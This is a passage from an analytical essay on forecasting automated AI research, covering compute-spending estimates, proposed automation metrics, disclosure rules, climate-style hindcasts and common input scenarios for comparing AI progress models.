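Outsiders can already estimate some of the totals. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Kwa's eight-parameter model assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year. Over two years, fourfold growth gives a factor of 16, and 2.6-fold growth a factor of about 7. But spending is only a rough guide to research compute, because it also covers serving customers.

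A structural model needs to know how that total divides between training, experiments, AI agents that do research, and customers. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for following the automation of AI research, and rate how feasible each one is and how sensitive the information would be. Five of them correspond closely to quantities in the models:

| Metric | Use in a structural model | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
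|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes to computing power | Weight of computing power in research | High | Moderate |
| Division of computing power between activities | Experiments and AI labour | Moderate to high | High |
| Number of researchers | Human labour | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Software efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
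| How researchers spend their time | Share of tasks that AI does | Moderate | Low to moderate |

The first metric would replace the guess of 0.59 to 0.75 in Ho and Whitfill's formula. The adjusted value of r would be about 0.4 at the lower end of that range and 0.2 at the upper end. The feedback fades at both ends, so better accounts would change only how quickly it does. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, that training runs are getting larger, or that chips cost more. The second metric would help distinguish these explanations, because automation should increase the computing power a company uses to run its own research agents.

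A modeller must also correct total research spending for changes in prices, but no standard index fits an industry in which computing power gets rapidly cheaper and wages do not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies publish their own index alongside the total.

Most of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened. Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that has automated every research task except one, such as choosing the overall direction. The metrics would show almost complete automation, even though the people doing the last task still limited the pace of progress. Automating that task would barely change the metrics but could speed up progress enormously.

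Disclosure rules have yielded few of these numbers so far. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a modeller can't learn from a description of procedures how many experiments a company ran. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, which many companies stopped publishing in 2024.

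METR's visit to Anthropic went further than either law, but it was voluntary, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report. According to Globaia, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

Companies may withhold more as their models get better at research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected developers to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, mainly to avoid helping competitors and because computing power is scarce. The sample may not be typical, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. But if the seventeen are right, public benchmark scores will lag further behind the abilities of the models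 that do the research, and forecasters will have more need of companies' internal figures.

Almost all the interviewees favoured measures to increase transparency. Chan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies report the sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. Totals would be enough for many models but less useful for the AI Futures Model, which simulates the leading company. Someone independent would still have to check the figures, because a company that fears regulation has a reason to understate how much it has automated.

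### Separating wrong inputs from wrong mechanisms

Forecasters could use real inputs to find out why a model failed. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues did this for climate science in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), which compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten agreed with observations.

A projection can miss because its authors assumed the wrong emissions or because their model responded wrongly to them. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of forcing, the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other outside influences:

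implied response = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. They calculated this ratio for each projection and for the real world. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. The middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 overstated the warming by about half, but mostly because it assumed too much growth in methane and in the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, so the model's physics was much better than its forecast.

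For a similar calculation in AI, suppose a model published two years ago assumed that training compute would grow ninefold by now, and predicted a gain of 20 points on a capability index. Ninefold growth is 3.2 doublings, so the model implied 6.3 points per doubling. Suppose training compute actually grew 16-fold, or four doublings, and the index rose by 30 points. With the correct compute figure, the model would have predicted about 25. Half of the ten-point error came from the assumption about training compute, and the other half from the model's mechanism or from unmeasured inputs.

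The simple ratio works for climate because warming is roughly proportional to forcing. In AI, progress also depends on staff and on AI's own contribution, and additional experiments take time to have an effect. Forecasters should therefore rerun the whole model with the actual inputs. They should also use the code exactly as it was at the time of the forecast, because anyone who adjusts a model after seeing the result can make it fit.

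The AI Futures Model is a good candidate because its August 2026 version used old data on computing power and staff. That version gave November's speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance, and someone could now rerun it with estimates of what companies actually used in 2026. If the chance rose to 20 per cent, outdated inputs would explain much of the surprise. If it stayed below 4 per cent, the fault would lie in the equations, the parameter values or METR's estimate.

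Kwa objects to hindcasts because AI did so little research before 2025. That objection is sound for 2020 to 2024, but in 2026 AI was doing a substantial share of the work. A test on that one year can show that a model is bad, though it is too short to confirm one. The test should also include a plain trend fitted on the same date. If a structural model is given the true inputs and still does no better than the trend, its extra parameters are not justified.

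When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts in 2020 what AI forecasters should work on, validating forecasts was already among the highest priorities.

### The same scenarios for every model

Running Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model on the same scenarios, as CMIP does with climate models, would show how much of the gap between their forecasts comes from different assumptions about chips and staff.

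The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), considers three paths to 2030 plausible: progress slows or stops, continues at current rates, or accelerates dramatically. These are useful for planning, but they describe outcomes, and a modeller can't enter "progress slows" into a model that is supposed to calculate progress. A scenario for a model has to give the inputs, as an emissions scenario does. For AI, a small common set might contain these:

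| Scenario | Training compute | Compute for experiments | Research done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth continues | Grows | Grows | Unrestricted |
| Investment stalls in 2028 | Levels off | Levels off | Unrestricted |
| Cap on training runs | Frozen | Grows | Unrestricted |
| Freeze on AI computing power | Frozen | Frozen | Unrestricted |
| Limit on automated research | Grows | Grows | Restricted |

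The last three are deliberate slowdowns. At the growth rates in Kwa's model, training compute accounts for 37 per cent of progress. Freezing it would end that contribution almost at once, while software kept improving. Freezing all computing power would also slow software progress, but only gradually, as researchers ran short of it for experiments. Limiting automated research would remove some or all of the speed-up that AI now gives research, and prevent it from growing.

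A model that leaves out computing power for experiments, as the first *AI 2027* model did, would predict the same result for a cap on training runs as for a freeze on all AI computing power. It therefore couldn't help officials choose between the two. The AI Futures Project's published dates don't help either, because they assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

Fixed inputs leave out the way investment responds to progress. If AI systems improve faster than expected, companies will buy more chips, and if a government announces a cap for next year, they may rush to train before it takes effect. Climate modellers deal with a milder version of this problem by running two kinds of experiment. In one they fix the concentration of carbon dioxide, and in the other they fix only emissions and use the model to calculate how much the land and oceans absorb. AI modellers could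 begin with fixed inputs, then use each model to calculate investment as well. The difference between the two sets of results would show how much of a forecast depends on assumptions about investors.

It would also help to test the models on a scenario that nobody expects, such as a sudden tenfold increase in research labour with computing power fixed. Modellers would compare how much faster each model predicts software would improve in the following year. Models that gave similar dates for an Automated Coder might give very different answers here, which would show that their agreement on dates was partly luck.

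Sarma and colleagues recommend a public record of the assumptions in each major model, along with independent replications, competing models, and teams whose job is to find conditions under which the forecasts fail. Common scenarios would make this work easier because critics could trace a difference between two results to the equations without first reconstructing two sets of inputs. Forecasters could also separate model uncertainty from scenario uncertainty, as Hawkins and Sutton did for climate.

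### What could be ready within a year

A few modelling teams could run an intercomparison without new data. They would have to agree on a table of inputs and a list of results to report, then run models that mostly exist already. They could finish a first round in a few months. Teams that have kept their old code could also produce a hindcast for 2026 in that time, although outsiders' estimates of computing power would limit its precision.

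Within a year, companies could publish the share of their research spending that goes to computing power, because, according to Chan and colleagues, they already track these costs for budgets and taxes. They could also survey their managers in that time. A company willing to set aside the computing power could run a randomised experiment with different amounts of AI labour within the year too, but it would cover short projects rather than a whole research programme. Confidential reporting on how companies divide their chips will probably take longer, because governments and companies must first agree on definitions and on who may see the figures.

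Nobody can measure the returns to fully automated research in advance, so forecasters will have to keep a wide range for r and narrow it as automation proceeds. They may not have long. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest timelines, most of the research they propose would come too late, and Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The intercomparison and the hindcast should therefore come first, because modellers can start both without permission from an AI company.
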